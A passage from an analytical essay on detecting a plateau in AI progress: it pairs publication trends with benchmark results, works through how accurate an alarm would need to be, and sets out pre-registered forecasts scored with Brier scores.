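Direct measures have weaknesses, so texts could supplement them. *Measuring AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that the US government continuously monitor publication patterns across AI, including preprints, and check them against results on technical benchmarks. The method starts from CSET's Map of Science, which groups the world's research papers into clusters. People who know the subfield then examine whether fast growth in papers comes with better performance. CSET tried this on recognising the same person in images from different cameras, identifying speakers by their voices, and generating images.

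The FUSE programme also scanned the literature continuously, but CSET points out that it did not include performance measurements. CSET describes its own method as a prototype and explicitly not as an attempt to forecast. Its logic nevertheless fits the definition of saturation, in which performance stalls although effort continues. Publications give a rough indication of effort, and benchmarks show whether the effort is paying off:

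| | Scores rising | Scores flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Papers increasing** | Work continues and pays off | Possible saturation, or an exhausted benchmark |
| **Papers flat or falling** | Researchers may have moved into companies that publish little | Effort may have stopped, so the limit is unknown |

The upper right-hand cell deserves the most attention once the analyst has ruled out an exhausted benchmark. The papers column is the weaker part of the scheme for AI, because researchers now use language models to help write so many papers. Spending on computing power would probably be a better measure of effort at the leading companies.

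### What an alarm would be worth

Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a plateau in any given year, and that an alarm for it is as accurate as the one in the earlier example of 100 technologies, with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. The chance of a plateau would then be about 31 per cent in a year with an alarm and about 3 per cent in a year without one.

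Nobody knows the true yearly chance of a plateau, but 10 per cent is a reasonable figure to start from. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the present trend began in 2019, it is seven years old. The rule then gives a chance of 1 − 7 ÷ 8, or 12.5 per cent, that it ends within one year, and 1 − 7 ÷ 9, or 22 per cent, that it ends within two. The essay's main example of people calling an end too soon is Ge and colleagues' curve. It also cites UN forecasts that falling birth rates were about to flatten and official forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off.

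The value of an alarm depends mostly on how rarely it misfires. With the same hit rate of 80 per cent:

| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 18 per cent |

Several alarms together are less convincing than they seem, because signals about AI are seldom independent. If three independent signals, each with an 80 per cent detection rate and a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, all went off in the same year, the chance of a plateau would rise from 10 to 31, then 64, then 88 per cent. But a disappointing model release can make both press coverage and expert discussion more negative and reduce the number of enthusiastic papers. An analyst who counted these as three confirmations would be counting one event three times.

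### How to test a signal fairly

AI's history can't be used to estimate the hit rate, because it contains no plateau to detect. Seven years without a plateau doesn't show that plateaus are very unlikely, since a run that long would still happen 48 per cent of the time if the chance of one were 10 per cent each year. A test therefore has to use past technologies as well as AI, and fix its rules before anyone sees the results.

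The test needs to define the event being predicted, using a named performance measure and a number. Even a halving of the growth rate may not be what people mean by a plateau. If the doubling time of METR's horizons went from 3.6 to 7.2 months, growth would halve but still be at about its average pace from 2019 to early 2025. A stricter definition might be that the best published horizon fails to double in 24 months while companies keep increasing their spending on computing power. The test also needs a rule for when a set of tasks runs out, such as requiring at least five models to take both the old set and the new one.

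Analysts should choose the search terms using only documents available on the date of the forecast, then freeze them and store a copy of the database. Otherwise the terms will reflect hindsight, as the 2018 keywords for AI patents did. Language models cause the same problem less visibly. Text up to 2026 records that lithium batteries beat small fuel cells, so a model trained on it may score patents from 2008 with hindsight. Any model used this way should be trained only on text written before the forecast date.

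The past cases used in the test must include technologies that stalled, such as processor clock speed and airliner cruising speed, and technologies that only looked as if they would, such as optical lithography. Better still, the researchers would use every technology in an existing collection of performance records, and add the 13 that Farmer and Lafond dropped because their costs had not clearly improved. People who have not seen any of the texts should date the plateaus from the performance data alone. Otherwise, a fall in patents could influence the date it is supposed to predict.

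A small sample would leave the answer very uncertain. If a signal caught 8 of 10 plateaus and gave false alarms in 18 of 90 other cases, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, and its false-alarm rate from 12 to 30 per cent. With a 10 per cent yearly risk of a plateau, the chance that an alarm is right could then be anywhere from 14 to 47 per cent.

Researchers who forecast AI trends should publish dated probabilities in advance. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Because the numbers were public, anyone could see how large the error was and in which direction.

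Forecasts with a stated reason are especially useful to register. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies use their computing power. They have been moving it into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Without buying more chips, a company that devotes 1 per cent of its computing power to this can increase that amount 50-fold, but one that already devotes half can at most double it. An analyst could test this explanation separately from the forecast by looking for the shift in company disclosures.

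A text signal should be compared with forecasts that take almost no effort to make. One extends the existing trend. In January 2026 that implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, which was too low, so a signal that had predicted the acceleration would have beaten it. Another assigns the same 10 per cent chance of a plateau every year.

The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and what happened (1 for a plateau and 0 for none), gives a fair comparison. Take 100 years with 10 plateaus. Lower scores are better:

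| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Says 10 per cent every year | 0.090 |
| Says 31 per cent after an alarm and 3 per cent otherwise | 0.075 |
| Treats every alarm as certain, and silence as safety | 0.200 |

When used with care, the signal improves on the constant forecast by about a sixth, but someone who believes every alarm does more than twice as badly as someone who ignores them all. The researchers should also test whether the text signal improves a forecast that already uses performance data, since a signal that only repeats the benchmark results would look accurate without improving the forecast.

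If AI as a whole has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a plateau each year, researchers would have to run a test for about ten years to expect to see one. They could get results sooner by registering forecasts for 20 or 30 narrower abilities, such as speech recognition, computer vision and writing software, because some will probably level off earlier than others. These abilities often improve together because they share the same underlying models, so 30 of them would provide much less evidence than 30 unrelated technologies.
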